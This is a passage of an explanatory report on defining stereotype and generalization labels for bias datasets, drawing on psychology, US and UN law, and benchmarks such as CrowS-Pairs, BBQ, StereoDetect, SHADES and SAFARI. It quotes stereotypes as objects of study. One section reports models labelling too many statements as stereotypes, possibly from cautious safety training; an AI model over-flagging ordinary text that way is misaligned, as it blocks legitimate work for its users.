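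The case for symmetry is partly practical. Annotators don't have to decide which groups are disadvantaged, which can vary by country. Christians, for example, are a majority in some places and a persecuted minority in others. Beliefs about the two groups in a comparison also tend to go together, so someone who says that men are natural leaders implies something about women. And a US employer that screens managers' messages with a detector needs to detect hostile remarks about men or white employees, since Title VII protects them too.

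BBQ avoids part of the dispute by identifying the target separately for each stereotype. An item on the belief that Black people use drugs can pair a Black person with an Asian person, and an item on HIV pairs a gay man with a lesbian woman. Neither comparison requires one of the two groups to be advantaged in general.

Symmetrical labels with a separate record of the targeted group seem the better choice for a detector. Anyone who cares mainly about disadvantaged groups can then filter the results, but users of one-sided data can't recover examples that nobody collected. Equal coverage doesn't require anyone to treat the harms as equal. The Legal Defense Fund's *Ames v. Ohio* supported Title VII's protections for all employees while stressing that Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people already face persistent barriers to opportunity.

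A benchmark for language models may instead aim to test whether a model is biased against particular groups. The one-sided design of CrowS-Pairs suits that purpose, and its score shows the direction of any bias. Lan and colleagues chose a symmetrical score for one of the McBE tasks. They put several words in turn into the same sentence and measure how much the model's probabilities vary, so a preference for any one of the words lowers the score.

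### People who belong to more than one category

Lists of this kind treat race, sex and class separately, but some stereotypes are about a combination. The standard example is the "angry Black woman". Many people who hold this stereotype would not describe women in general as angry, so it is more than a belief about Black people added to a belief about women. Researchers call groups defined by such combinations intersectional.

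Nangia and colleagues let crowdworkers write sentences that involved more than one category, but asked them to choose only the category that fitted best. They had found that letting people choose several made the choices much less reliable. Asking for one category is a reasonable way to get clean data, but it hides the combination. A pair of sentences about an angry Black woman is counted under either race or gender, and a researcher who looks only at the totals for each category can't tell that it involves both.

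It may also remove some of these examples. CrowS-Pairs excludes any pair whose category the approving annotators cannot agree on by majority vote. One pair, about Chinese or American people eating "gross things", was kept by a single vote, with three votes for race and two for nationality. Nangia and colleagues treat this split as a sign that the sentence involves both categories, not as an error. Sentences that involve two categories are the most likely to split the annotators, so the rule is more likely to exclude them.

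Parrish and colleagues gave two intersections their own sets of 25 templates: gender with race, and socioeconomic status with race. Suppose the stereotype is that Black women are angry. The model reads about two people and has to say who was angry, although the text doesn't reveal it. One of the two is always a Black woman, and the other varies:

- A Black man, who differs from her only in sex.
- A white woman, who differs only in race.
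- A white man, who differs in both.

A model that only associates Black people with anger should choose the Black woman over the white woman and the white man, but should show no preference between her and the Black man. A model that responds to the combination of race and sex should choose her in all three comparisons. The test is not conclusive, because a model with one bias about race and another about sex could produce the same pattern.

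Parrish and colleagues found the results too inconsistent to conclude that any model was responding to more than one aspect of a person's identity. They suggest the answers may have been too similar, since the two people often share a race or a sex. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

Covering every combination would take a lot of work. Nine categories make 36 pairs, of which BBQ includes two. At 25 templates per pair, all 36 would need 900 templates, almost three times as many as BBQ contains in total. It would take less work to write items only for documented stereotypes about combined groups. For a detector, annotators could also record the group in the sentence's own words, such as "Black women", and sort the groups into categories later.

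### What a legal list offers and what it costs

The main advantage of a legal list is that a public authority has already chosen the groups. If a customer asks why a detector covers religion but not football supporters, the developer can cite a statute instead of defending a personal opinion. The list is also fairly stable. Title VII has named the same five grounds since 1964, and researchers who use similar categories can compare their results over several years. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) used the nine CrowS-Pairs categories five years after their release.

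The details of the list change over time and differ between EEOC pages. The Supreme Court decided only in 2020 that "sex" in Title VII covers sexual orientation and transgender status. The EEOC page quoted earlier has "transgender status", while the EEOC's *Employees & Applicants* has "gender identity", which more obviously includes non-binary people. Anyone who copies the list should note the page and the date.

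A bigger problem is that the list is specific to one country. Both CrowS-Pairs and BBQ come with warnings that they cover biases found in the United States and that a good score is not evidence about bias in other cultures. Lan and colleagues mention a Chinese stereotype that people from Henan province are often involved in petty theft. A belief that people hold about a province of their own country fits awkwardly under national origin, so McBE needs a category for region.

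A taxonomy that takes its groups from the law also omits the groups the law leaves out. If Lan and colleagues had included only the groups that Chinese labour and disability laws explicitly protect, they would have left out sexual minorities. Such omissions are a serious weakness because people without legal protection may be especially exposed to hostile language.

Some of the gaps make sense in employment law but not in a text taxonomy. Employers often have good reasons to consider an applicant's education, and the law lets them. Those reasons don't justify the sentence "People without degrees are stupid". A group's absence from the EEOC's list is therefore a weak reason to leave it out of a dataset, and Powers and colleagues were right to include education even though they cite no law for it.

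Labels can mislead readers when a taxonomy adds categories to the legal list but keeps the legal vocabulary. The abstract of *CrowS-Pairs* refers to "protected demographic groups in the US", although two of the nine categories, physical appearance and socioeconomic status, have no such protection under the laws the EEOC enforces. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, then says the dataset covers a broader range of "protected attributes" than many earlier ones. A reader could easily conclude that American employers may not reject people for being fat or poor. To prevent this, a taxonomy can state beside each category whether it comes from a statute, from documented stereotypes or from its creators' own judgment.

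## Defining a label for stereotypes

Once a taxonomy has a list of groups, its creators have to decide which claims about those groups count as stereotypes. "Women are gossips" is an easy case. Flattering claims, accurate claims, beliefs that only one person holds and remarks about a single employee are harder, and psychologists' definitions differ on all of them.

### The choices in a psychological definition

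In 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann described stereotypes as "pictures in our heads", a description that Cignarella and colleagues list among the first accounts of the concept. Such a picture may or may not be accurate, favorable or widely shared. Later writers added conditions that exclude some of these pictures.

The psychologist Gordon Allport added a condition about truth by calling a stereotype "an exaggerated belief associated with a category". *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, a study that quotes him, describes two ways to exaggerate. A speaker can overstate the trait, by claiming that Irish people get drunk every day, or overstate how many people have it, by claiming that every Irish person gets drunk.

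In 1996 the psychologists Hilton and von Hippel defined stereotypes as "beliefs about the characteristics, attributes, and behaviors of members of certain groups", without requiring that the beliefs be exaggerated. Doughman and Khreich (2022) call this the standard view in *Gender Bias in Text* and use it in their taxonomy of gender bias.

Neither definition requires the belief to be negative, and research on the content of stereotypes suggests that this is right. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and others published in 2002, people judge groups by warmth (friendliness and honesty) and competence (ability). Many groups are rated high on one and low on the other. For example, people often see older people as warm but not very competent, so an annotator who looked only for insults would miss the belief that they are warm.

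The 2016 agency-beliefs-communion model adds a third dimension, whether a group's values and opinions resemble one's own. Cignarella and colleagues give the example of a new coworker who is friendly and good at the job but may still seem distant because of very different political views. This dimension makes it even harder to sort stereotypes into positive and negative, because a statement like "Farmers are conservative" could be praise or criticism depending on who hears it.

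Positive stereotypes can also do harm, as the lack of fit model shows. *True and Moral by Repetition*, a study of how people respond to positive stereotypes such as "Elderly people are wise", suggests that people may express these instead when social norms make negative stereotypes unacceptable. If so, a label restricted to negative beliefs would miss more stereotypes in settings where people are more careful about what they say.

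The definition also has to settle whether a stereotype must be widely shared. Psychologists distinguish consensual stereotypes, which members of a community hold in common, from personal stereotypes, which an individual holds. Someone may believe that left-handed people make bad cooks, but few readers would recognize this as a stereotype. Researchers survey a sample of a community to find out what its members believe, but an annotator with one sentence has to rely on memory.

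Finally, a definition has to either include or exclude remarks about one person. Stereotypes are beliefs about groups, but people often express them by talking about an individual. Doughman and Khreich include the example "Mary must love dolls because all girls like playing with them", which states a belief about girls and applies it to Mary. Without the second half, the sentence would be only about Mary, and an annotator would have to guess why the speaker thought she loved dolls.

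### The dispute over accuracy

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether stereotypes tend to be false. To test this, researchers ask people what they believe about a group, measure the group itself and compare the two. *The White Ceiling Heuristic and the Underestimation of Asian-American Income* refers to more than 20 such studies, on topics including race, sex, occupation and nationality. It describes the match between belief and fact as one of the strongest effects in social psychology, although the paper itself examines a case in which people get the facts wrong.

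Gender stereotypes are fairly accurate in these tests. *Tears or Fears?*, a study of beliefs about men's and women's taste in films, describes earlier research on 17 characteristics. People judged most of the sex differences accurately and overestimated only those in aggression and verbal ability.

There is also evidence that some stereotypes are inaccurate. *Tears or Fears?* also describes university students who believed that men got better grades in a set of "masculine" subjects, when in fact women did. *What Are Lay Theories of Social Class?* found that people were wrong about how class relates to many basic tendencies, such as empathy and openness, but were fairly accurate about health and well-being. One explanation it offers is that people have few close relationships across class lines, and health is easier to observe from a distance than empathy. *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes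 in moral foundations* supports the accuracy researchers overall, but lists stereotypes about political groups and national character as exceptions.

Allport's idea that stereotypes exaggerate real differences has mixed support. A review by the psychologist Clark McCauley found little evidence that people generally exaggerate them. In one study, white students underestimated some of the differences between Black and white people. But people may give lower estimates when a large one would make them look prejudiced. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* therefore looked at politics, where people readily admit that they prefer their own side, and found that people did exaggerate the moral differences between liberals and conservatives.

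The two sides can both be right, because researchers measure accuracy in more than one way. Suppose women make up 20%, 40% and 60% of the workers in three occupations, and people guess 10%, 40% and 70%. The guesses correlate perfectly with the real percentages, but people exaggerate the gap between the highest and lowest occupations, putting it at 60 points when it is 40. A study that reports the correlation would support the view that stereotypes are accurate, while one that reports the gap would support Allport.

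Most of this research also concerns beliefs that researchers can check, such as beliefs about incomes or grades. Beliefs about who gossips are harder to check because nobody publishes statistics on gossiping. Even an accurate belief about a group's average can be wrong about many of its members, including a particular job applicant.

It makes sense to label a statement as a stereotype regardless of whether it is true, because annotators can't check the facts behind every sentence and experts disagree about some of those facts. This approach doesn't assume that most stereotypes are false, and a taxonomy's documentation should state plainly that the label doesn't mean a statement is false.

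### Stereotyped remarks in Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins

American law also treats the accuracy of a stereotype as irrelevant, at least in its best-known case on stereotyping. In 1982 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse considered 88 people for partnership. Ann Hopkins was the only woman, and 7 of the firm's 662 partners were women. She had played a key role in winning a $25 million contract with the State Department, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of securing major contracts. The firm put her candidacy on hold, and after her office declined to propose her again, she sued under Title VII.

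The firm had invited all its partners to comment on the candidates, and 32 commented on Hopkins. The opinions on FindLaw quote some of the remarks:

- One partner called her "macho".
- Another suggested that she "overcompensated for being a woman".
- A third advised "a course at charm school".
- Thomas Beyer, who had the job of explaining the decision to her, told her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely", and to wear make-up and jewelry.

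Fiske testified for Hopkins as an expert witness. She had not met Hopkins or the partners and worked mainly from the written comments, much as an annotator would. She concluded that stereotyping had probably influenced the decision, but admitted that she could not be certain whether any particular comment resulted from it. Some of the remarks she relied on did not mention sex. For example, one partner who hardly knew Hopkins wrote that staff "universally disliked" her. Fiske thought such harsh judgments were likely to come from stereotyping because Hopkins was the only woman in the pool and the criteria were subjective.

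The law professor Martha Chamallas describes the research behind this testimony in *Listening to Dr. Fiske* (1990). Fiske relied most on the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who had studied people from groups that make up about 15% or less of an organization. Colleagues tend to see such people as representatives of their group and expect them to fit its image. A woman who is tough and funny may then get a reputation only for being tough. Chamallas thinks Fiske gave the best reasons for Hopkins to win but persuaded few of the judges. Even Justice William Brennan, who defended Fiske, was tempted to call her testimony "merely icing on Hopkins' cake", since anyone could recognize the stereotype in the charm school remark.

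The Supreme Court decided Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins in 1989 without a majority opinion. Brennan wrote for four justices that an employer who acts on a belief that a woman "cannot be aggressive, or that she must not be" acts on the basis of gender. This covers both descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes. The trial judge had accepted that some complaints about Hopkins were justified, but Brennan asked whether partners had reacted to her personality as they did because she was a woman, so it didn't matter whether she really was abrasive.

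The justices did not treat the remarks as unlawful in themselves. Brennan wrote that stereotyped remarks can be evidence that gender played a part in a decision, but they "do not inevitably prove" it. Hopkins won this point because she could connect the remarks to the outcome. The firm had asked for the comments, some of them reflected stereotypes, the board that made the decision gave them weight, and nobody at the firm disclaimed the stereotyped ones. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result, wanted direct evidence that sex had been a substantial factor and did not think "stray remarks" were enough. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, wrote that Title VII "creates no independent cause of action for sex stereotyping".

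The Court sent the case back so the firm could try to prove it would have made the same decision anyway. Under the 1989 ruling, such proof would have cleared the firm of all liability. Congress changed the law in 1991, and such proof now only limits what the employee can recover.

A detector could have found Beyer's advice in the firm's files, and a lawyer would have found it useful. The detector would probably have missed "universally disliked", because those words are suspicious only to someone who knows who wrote them and about whom.

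### Wrongful stereotyping in human-rights law

Human-rights lawyers distinguish a stereotype, which is a belief, from stereotyping, which is applying that belief to someone. EIGE, the European Union's gender equality institute, defines gender stereotyping as ascribing attributes, characteristics or roles to an individual solely because she or he is a woman or a man. The definition comes from *Gender Stereotyping as a Human Rights Violation* (2013), a report by the legal scholar Simone Cusack for the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

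A report to the UN Human Rights Council distinguishes harmful gender stereotypes from wrongful gender stereotyping. A gender stereotype is harmful if it limits people's freedom to develop their abilities, pursue a career or decide how to live. Applying the stereotype to someone is wrongful if this leads to a violation of human rights. For example, the belief that physics is for boys is harmful if it keeps girls from considering the subject. If a state school acts on that belief by barring girls from physics, the stereotyping is wrongful because it violates their right to equal education.

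The same report's definition of a gender stereotype includes the roles that women and men "are or should be" performing, so it covers prescriptions as well as descriptions.

The CEDAW Committee, which monitors the UN convention on discrimination against women, has been writing more detailed guidance on stereotypes. Its *General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (2026) appeared as a draft in March. UN Women's *Five Asian solutions for new global guidance on dismantling gender stereotypes* (2026), a report on a June consultation about the draft, quotes a committee member calling it "a practical tool for holding States accountable". The recommendation is addressed to governments, so even the final version would not tell a company which sentences to remove.

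Even small differences in wording can be contentious. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to CEDAW General Recommendation No 41* (2026) asked the committee to replace "notion" with "belief" in a passage on older women, because "notion" seemed to trivialize entrenched prejudice. Völkerrechtsblog's *Women Are Mothers as the Worst Stereotype of All* makes the more basic objection that an approach based on stereotypes can be only part of a solution to gender inequality, since people are often attacked because of their gender even when they conform to the stereotype.

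An annotator could apply the UN definition of a gender stereotype to text fairly easily. The terms "harmful" and "wrongful" are harder to apply because they depend on what happens to people afterwards. A taxonomy with a "harmful stereotype" label would need some evidence of effects, or a different name for the label.

### How the concept became a label

Doughman and Khreich divide stereotypes into two types. Societal stereotypes depict traditional gender roles that reflect social norms, as in "Senators need their wives to support them throughout their campaigns". Behavioural stereotypes apply generalized attributes and traits to a person or gender, as in "All boys are aggressive". The division resembles the one between roles and traits, but it is hard to apply. They use "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company" as an example of a societal stereotype in the text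 of their paper and of a behavioural one in its overview table.

Their other categories overlap with these two. "Women are incompetent at work" is their example of hostile sexism, but it also fits the Hilton and von Hippel definition. The sixth example sentence, about the programmer and his laptop, comes from the same taxonomy, where it is labeled a "generic he" rather than a stereotype. Someone could reasonably object that the pronoun expresses a belief about who programs computers.

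Doughman and Khreich report good agreement among nine annotators (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75), but those annotators labelled generic pronouns. The released datasets and word lists do not cover the two stereotype subtypes, so they do not show whether annotators could have distinguished the subtypes.

A more precise definition comes from Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*. Their dataset, StereoDetect, represents each stereotype by four elements:

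- **Target:** the social group, such as "Bengalis".
- **Relation:** the verb that connects the group to the attribute, such as "eat".
- **Attribute:** what the statement ascribes to the group, such as "rice and fish every day".
- **Community:** the society in which people hold the belief, here the United States.

The definition includes the relation because the same group and attribute can form opposite claims when joined by "love" or "hate". It includes the community because the same claim may be a stereotype in one country but not in another.

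Shejole and Bhattacharyya separate four terms that other datasets often mix up. A stereotype is an overgeneralization that a society widely endorses. An anti-stereotype is an overgeneralization that the society would never expect, such as "Football players are weak". Stereotypical bias means using a stereotype to judge someone, for example by assuming that a new neighbour has the traits people ascribe to his group. Bias is any favouring or disfavouring of people, with or without a stereotype.

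The dataset has 9,112 sentences. The researchers rewrote sentences from two existing collections, partly because one of them, StereoSet, has known flaws. They also added facts from Wikipedia and false statements that contain no generalization. These neutral sentences train a detector to distinguish mentioning a group from stereotyping it. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that a detector trained on an earlier dataset labelled "My dog is cute" a gender stereotype.

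The best StereoDetect model reached an F1 of 0.90 on stereotypes, while two detectors trained on other datasets scored 0.43 and 0.50 on the same test. The comparison favours StereoDetect, as its creators partly concede, because only their model had trained on sentences like those in the test. The results without training are more informative. Given only instructions, the same family of model scored 0.55 on stereotypes but 0.22 on anti-stereotypes. "Football players are weak" has the same form as a stereotype, so telling the two apart requires knowledge of what people usually believe about football players.

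Other taxonomies sort stereotypes by subject. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three language models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories. They sorted the answers into 14 dimensions, including morality, ability, status, health, emotions and appearance. Together, the 14 dimensions covered 88% to 94% of the answers, depending on the model, while warmth and competence alone covered 54% to 63%. A developer who checked a model only for these two would miss many stereotypes, such as those about a group's health or looks.

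Nicolas and Caliskan also found that the two models trained as chatbots gave answers that were positive on average. The models are old, but the finding is another reason not to limit the label to insults.

The definitions differ in what they require and cover:

| Definition | Must the belief be inaccurate or overgeneralized? | Must it be widely shared? | Does it cover applying the belief to one person? | Does it cover how people ought to be? |
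|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allport | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hilton and von Hippel | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Doughman and Khreich | No | No, though one subtype reflects social norms | Yes | Partly, through social roles |
| Shejole and Bhattacharyya | Yes | Yes | No, this is "stereotypical bias" | No |
| UN Human Rights Council | No | No | No, this is "stereotyping" | Yes |

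### Why trait labels miss prescriptions

The fifth example sentence, "She should dress more femininely if she wants promotion", is a shortened version of Beyer's advice to Hopkins. It expresses one of the most famous stereotypes in American law, but several of these definitions do not easily cover it.

StereoDetect's target should be a social group, but "she" is one woman. The relation would be "should dress" and the attribute "more femininely", but the sentence doesn't claim that women dress femininely. The sentence doesn't fit the definition of stereotypical bias very well either. The biased neighbour assumes that a member of a group has the group's traits, while Beyer could see that Hopkins lacked her group's traits and wanted her to acquire them.

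Doughman and Khreich's societal subtype comes closer because it mentions social norms. Nicolas and Caliskan's taxonomy would correctly place the sentence under appearance, but that label leaves out the demand. The GUS definition allows implicit stereotypes, so an annotator could include the sentence, although nothing in the definition specifically indicates that they should.

The problem also affects datasets that researchers adapt for new purposes. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses SHADES, a multilingual collection of stereotypes by Mitchell and colleagues (2025). Its method requires each sentence to name a group and then an attribute, so that researchers can swap one group for another. It also excludes sentences in which the attribute depends on the group, such as "Working women can't be good mothers". There are good technical reasons for these restrictions, but they reduce the 304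 stereotypes to 194 in English and 158 in Chinese before any measurement.

Missing prescriptive stereotypes matters because people who break them can be penalized, as Heilman's research on women at work shows. Annotators can find them fairly easily once they know to look. Words such as "should", "ought" and "ladylike" are useful clues, and so is advice that nobody would give to a man in the same job.

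### Stereotypes that only some communities recognize

If a label requires a stereotype to be widely shared, its definition must specify which group shares it. The SHADES dataset records whether people in 37 regions recognize each statement as a stereotype. It contains 728 statements in 16 languages, according to *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026). One of them, "Mexicans are lazy and don't get far", is a recognized stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China.

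Spliethöver and colleagues asked four language models whether people in a given country would recognize each statement as a stereotype. They gave the models a definition of a stereotype and two examples. They ran the test for the United States, the Netherlands and China, with instructions in English, Dutch and Chinese. Every statement in the data is a stereotype somewhere, so a model can't succeed by looking for sentences that generalize about a group.

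The models classified far too many statements as recognized stereotypes. With English instructions, they correctly rejected only 13% to 21% of the statements that were not recognized stereotypes in the United States, and GPT-5.2, the largest model, was among the worst. The models often did better when the instructions were in another language. Mistral, a French model, rejected 21% of these statements with English instructions and 42% with Chinese instructions, although the question was still about the United States.

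The researchers read several hundred of the models' explanations and found that answers in English were more often generic, with little about the country in question. They suspect that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, makes models treat any offensive-looking sentence with caution, but they did not test this thoroughly. The three other models are small, and GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off, so stronger systems may do better. The test would still be a good one for any detector that is said to work in several countries.

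Many stereotypes are missing from such datasets because nobody has asked the people who know them. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) collected stereotypes by telephone from 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Interviewers spoke the participants' preferred languages and asked each person for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their country, with no more than three about any one group. Participants also rated how offensive and how widespread each stereotype was.

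The result was 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages. More than half concern ethnic groups within the four countries, such as the belief that Kikuyu people in Kenya love money. A list of categories based on American employment law would put these under race or national origin, but a detector trained on American examples of those categories would be unlikely to recognize them. In Ghana, many stereotypes were about occupations, such as the beliefs that police officers are corrupt and that nurses are unprofessional.

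Verma and colleagues then checked whether six language models would link these groups and traits when nothing in the text gave them a reason to. In English, the rates ranged from 2.5% for GPT-4o on South African stereotypes to 36.2% for Gemini 3 Pro on Kenyan ones. For stereotypes from Ghana and Nigeria, all six models made the link more often in Akan and Hausa than in English. A developer who tested only in English would therefore underestimate how often models make these links in those two countries.

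Participants rated how widespread their own examples were, so a high rating shows only that one person thought a stereotype was common in the country. Interviewers also noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English translation, so translating sentences before labelling them could distort the labels.

SHADES and SAFARI record which stereotypes people recognize, whether or not they believe them. A person can recognize the stereotype that women are bad drivers and think it is nonsense. Recognition is a better test for a label than belief because annotators can more easily report what they have heard than estimate what their neighbours believe. They also don't have to admit to any prejudice of their own.

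### A model definition

A definition along these lines would take the most useful part of each source:

> A passage is a **stereotype** if it states or implies that members of a social group have, or should have, a particular trait, role or way of behaving, and people in a named community would recognize this as a common belief about the group. The passage may be about the whole group or apply the belief to one person. The belief may be flattering or insulting, and accurate or inaccurate.

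Annotators would record the group, the community, and whether the belief is descriptive or prescriptive. For the fifth example sentence, they would write "women", "United States" and "prescriptive". Annotators should come from the named community or know it well, and a project that covers several countries needs annotators for each.

The definition omits a good deal, partly on purpose:

- **Truth.** The label doesn't show that a belief is false, or even exaggerated.
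- **Harm and legality.** The label carries no information about whether the belief affected anyone, so it cannot establish wrongful stereotyping or a breach of Title VII.
- **The speaker's attitude.** A journalist who quotes a stereotype in order to criticize it would get the same label as someone who believes it, unless annotators also record whether the writer endorses the claim.
- **Private prejudices.** The belief about left-handed cooks falls outside the definition, however sincerely someone holds it. So do anti-stereotypes.
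- **Remarks that need a history.** "Universally disliked" would go unlabelled, although an expert witness found it revealing.
- **Measured averages.** Many people would recognize "On average, women live longer than men" as a common belief about women, but few would call it a stereotype. To exclude it, the taxonomy also needs a rule about how general a claim is.

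## Defining a label for generalizations

A rule about how general a claim is would fit naturally under a separate label for generalizations. But psychologists, linguists and judges all use the word "generalization", and each would apply a different test to the sentence "On average, women live longer than men". Text datasets use the word in other senses, including one that concerns only pronouns.

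### From a group to one of its members

In psychology, generalizing often means inferring that something one believes about a category is true of a particular member. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) describes the benefits and drawbacks of this. For example, a traveller who learns that the stranger beside him is a surgeon can guess a good deal about her before she speaks, but he ignores everything else about her, including the other groups she belongs to and the situation she is in.

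People also infer from an individual to a group, as in Beukeboom's example "Lucy helped her mother yesterday; girls are really helpful". Beukeboom does not think inferring in either direction is necessarily harmful, because people need to simplify a complicated social world. The harm comes when they forget how little a category tells them and confidently judge individuals by it.

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), Allport defined ethnic prejudice as an antipathy based on a "faulty and inflexible generalization". Suppose a man dislikes his new Dutch neighbour because he expects Dutch people to be rude. If he gives up this generalization after a few friendly conversations, it may have been faulty but it was not inflexible, so Allport would call it a mistaken prejudgment rather than a prejudice.

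An annotator usually can't apply this test, because a single sentence doesn't show how the man responds to evidence. He might say "Dutch people are rude" whether he is about to change his mind or never will. A long online argument may show how he responds.

### What a generic statement claims

Linguists and philosophers of language distinguish general claims that contain a quantifier, such as "all", "most" or "12% of", from generic statements, which have none. A quantifier indicates how many members of a group the claim covers. Beukeboom points out that one boy who dislikes trucks refutes "All boys play with trucks", but "Boys play with trucks" allows for exceptions.

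The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has shown that people's acceptance of a generic depends only loosely on how many members of the kind have the trait. People accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do, but reject "Ducks are female", although at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. They also accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although about 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it. Leslie argues that generics express a basic way of generalizing, which children use before they have mastered quantifiers. In her account, people who generalize this way rely on what seems characteristic of a kind, and they need only a few cases when the trait is dangerous. She argues that this contributes to prejudice, since violent crimes by a few members of a minority can lead people to accept a generic about the whole minority.

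Annotators therefore could not fact-check "Women are gossips" even if they had perfect data on gossiping, because no particular percentage would make the sentence true or false.

Generics may also affect what listeners believe about a group. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) tested this in *Cultural transmission of social essentialism*. Essentialism is the belief that members of a category share a deep and fixed nature. The researchers invented a group called Zarpies, who varied in race, sex and age, so nobody could already have a stereotype about them. Four-year-olds and adults learned about Zarpies from a picture book. Some heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same facts about one Zarpie at a time.

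Those who had heard generics developed more essentialist beliefs. In Beukeboom's summary of this research, people expected the traits to be innate, inevitable and stable. In another study in the same paper, the researchers led some parents to think of Zarpies in an essentialist way. These parents used more generics when they discussed Zarpies with their children, so they could pass on the belief without stating it.

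Later evidence complicates this account. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, used generics to describe a new social group to 240 American children aged 4 to 9. Some children heard about biological traits and others about cultural ones. The generics always led children to think that the traits were no accident, but the 4- and 5-year-olds attributed them to upbringing. The older children attributed them to either upbringing or an inborn nature, depending on the kind of trait. A taxonomy should therefore not treat every generic as a claim about inborn nature. It can record separately whether the text presents the trait as innate.

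### A true generalization in Los Angeles v. Manhart

American employment law concerns what people do with a generalization. In the 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired women the same monthly pension as comparable men. On average, the women lived a few years longer and collected more in total, so the department deducted 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's to cover the difference. Marie Manhart and other women sued under Title VII.

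In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for female employees who had taken home less pay than men because women live longer on average and so collect pensions for longer. Nobody disputed the difference in average lifespan. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Title VII protects individuals, so even a true generalization about women does not justify treating a woman worse when it may not fit her. Many of the department's female employees would die younger than the average man, after giving up pay throughout their careers to fund years of pension they would never receive.

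The department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men because they would be subsidizing women. Stevens replied that insurance always involves such subsidies. Healthy people help pay for the medical care of sick people, for example, and few people consider this unfair. The Court did not order the department to refund the past deductions, partly because pension administrators could reasonably have thought them lawful. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court held that employers also can't collect equal contributions and then pay women smaller pensions.

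The sentence "On average, women live longer than men" could appear in a population textbook and in a memo explaining the department's deductions. It harms nobody in the textbook, but in the memo it is the reason for an unlawful pay deduction, an example of what Alexander called a proxy. A labelling rule that exempts accurate claims, or one that exempts averages, would exempt the sentence in both places. Either rule may be sensible for a dataset of biased language, but neither gives an employer a legal defence.

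### Pronouns that assume a gender

*Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text* (Hitti, Jang and colleagues, 2019) uses "generalization" more narrowly than any other text taxonomy. It defines "gender generalization" as the use of a gendered pronoun for a gender-neutral noun when nothing in the context indicates the person's gender. One of its examples, which Doughman and Khreich later reused, is the sixth example sentence, "A programmer must always carry his laptop with him".

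The label excludes most of what other fields call generalizations. The same paper classifies "All boys are aggressive" as a behavioural stereotype instead. "A boy will always want to play with his ball" doesn't qualify either, because "boy" is already a male word. Hitti and colleagues acknowledge that this sentence expresses a stereotype, but the label depends only on the link between the noun and the pronoun.

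They chose this type of bias to start with because a program can search for it by grammar. Their program applied five filters to each sentence:

1. It looked for words that refer to the same thing, such as "programmer" and "his".
2. It kept the sentence only if one of those words was a gendered pronoun.
3. It removed sentences in which the pronoun referred to a named person, such as Jason.
4. It removed sentences in which the noun was itself gendered, according to its dictionary definition. "Landlady" failed this test and "landlord" passed.
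5. It removed sentences that linked pronouns only to each other, because the person they referred to must have appeared in an earlier sentence.

Hitti and colleagues first tried film reviews. The filters reduced 180,119 sentences to 7,876, but a sample of 1,000 were largely about particular actors, directors and characters. They then switched to nine texts from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, including the Federalist Papers, a beekeeping manual and the Boy Scouts Handbook. These had 55,966 sentences, of which 1,627 passed the filters. Crowdworkers labelled 808 of those, about half, as gender generalizations.

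The crowdworkers often disagreed, even though the definition seems simple to apply. Three workers who had passed a quality check judged each sentence. All three agreed on 637 sentences, and two of the three agreed on the other 990. Hitti and colleagues report a reliability of 61.14%. By these counts, any two judgments of the same sentence matched about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between two equally common labels. The researchers then checked 108 of the final labels and found 75% of them correct.

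Some of the errors were sentences with a different kind of gender bias, and others were long sentences with several people and pronouns. Labellers saw one sentence at a time, so missing context may have caused more errors. In the Boy Scouts Handbook, "he" may refer to a scout just because the scouts in the book are boys, but the word "scout" is neutral. Labellers gave the label to 61.2% of the candidates from that book and 27% of those from the Federalist Papers.

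Before collecting labels, Hitti and colleagues surveyed people who worked in linguistics, sociolinguistics and gender studies. All said that gender bias in writing has subtypes, and 90% identified gender generalization as one. The paper doesn't report how many people answered, so 90% could mean nine people out of ten. The survey is some evidence that experts recognize the problem, but the name is still likely to mislead readers who expect it to cover claims about men or women in general. "Gendered pronoun for an unspecified person" would be a clearer name.

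In a second survey of 44 participants, including crowdworkers, 77.3% preferred a yes-or-no question to a choice among all the subtypes. This is a good reason to ask annotators about one kind of bias at a time.

### Claims about a whole group

Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, use "generalization" more as a linguist would. According to an abstract of the paper on Google's research website, the researchers first asked annotators to detect stereotypes, then revised the definition several times and ended up with "generalizing language". The change made the task easier to define. An annotator has to know what people in a society believe to recognize a stereotype, but a sentence can generalize about a group even if nobody has heard the claim before.

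To find examples, Davani and colleagues took pairs of words such as "French" and "rude" from an existing collection and searched the web for sentences containing both. They gathered more than 50,000 sentences in English, Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Malay and Portuguese. Native speakers labelled the sentences in every language except English, for which the annotators worked in India and qualified by their proficiency.

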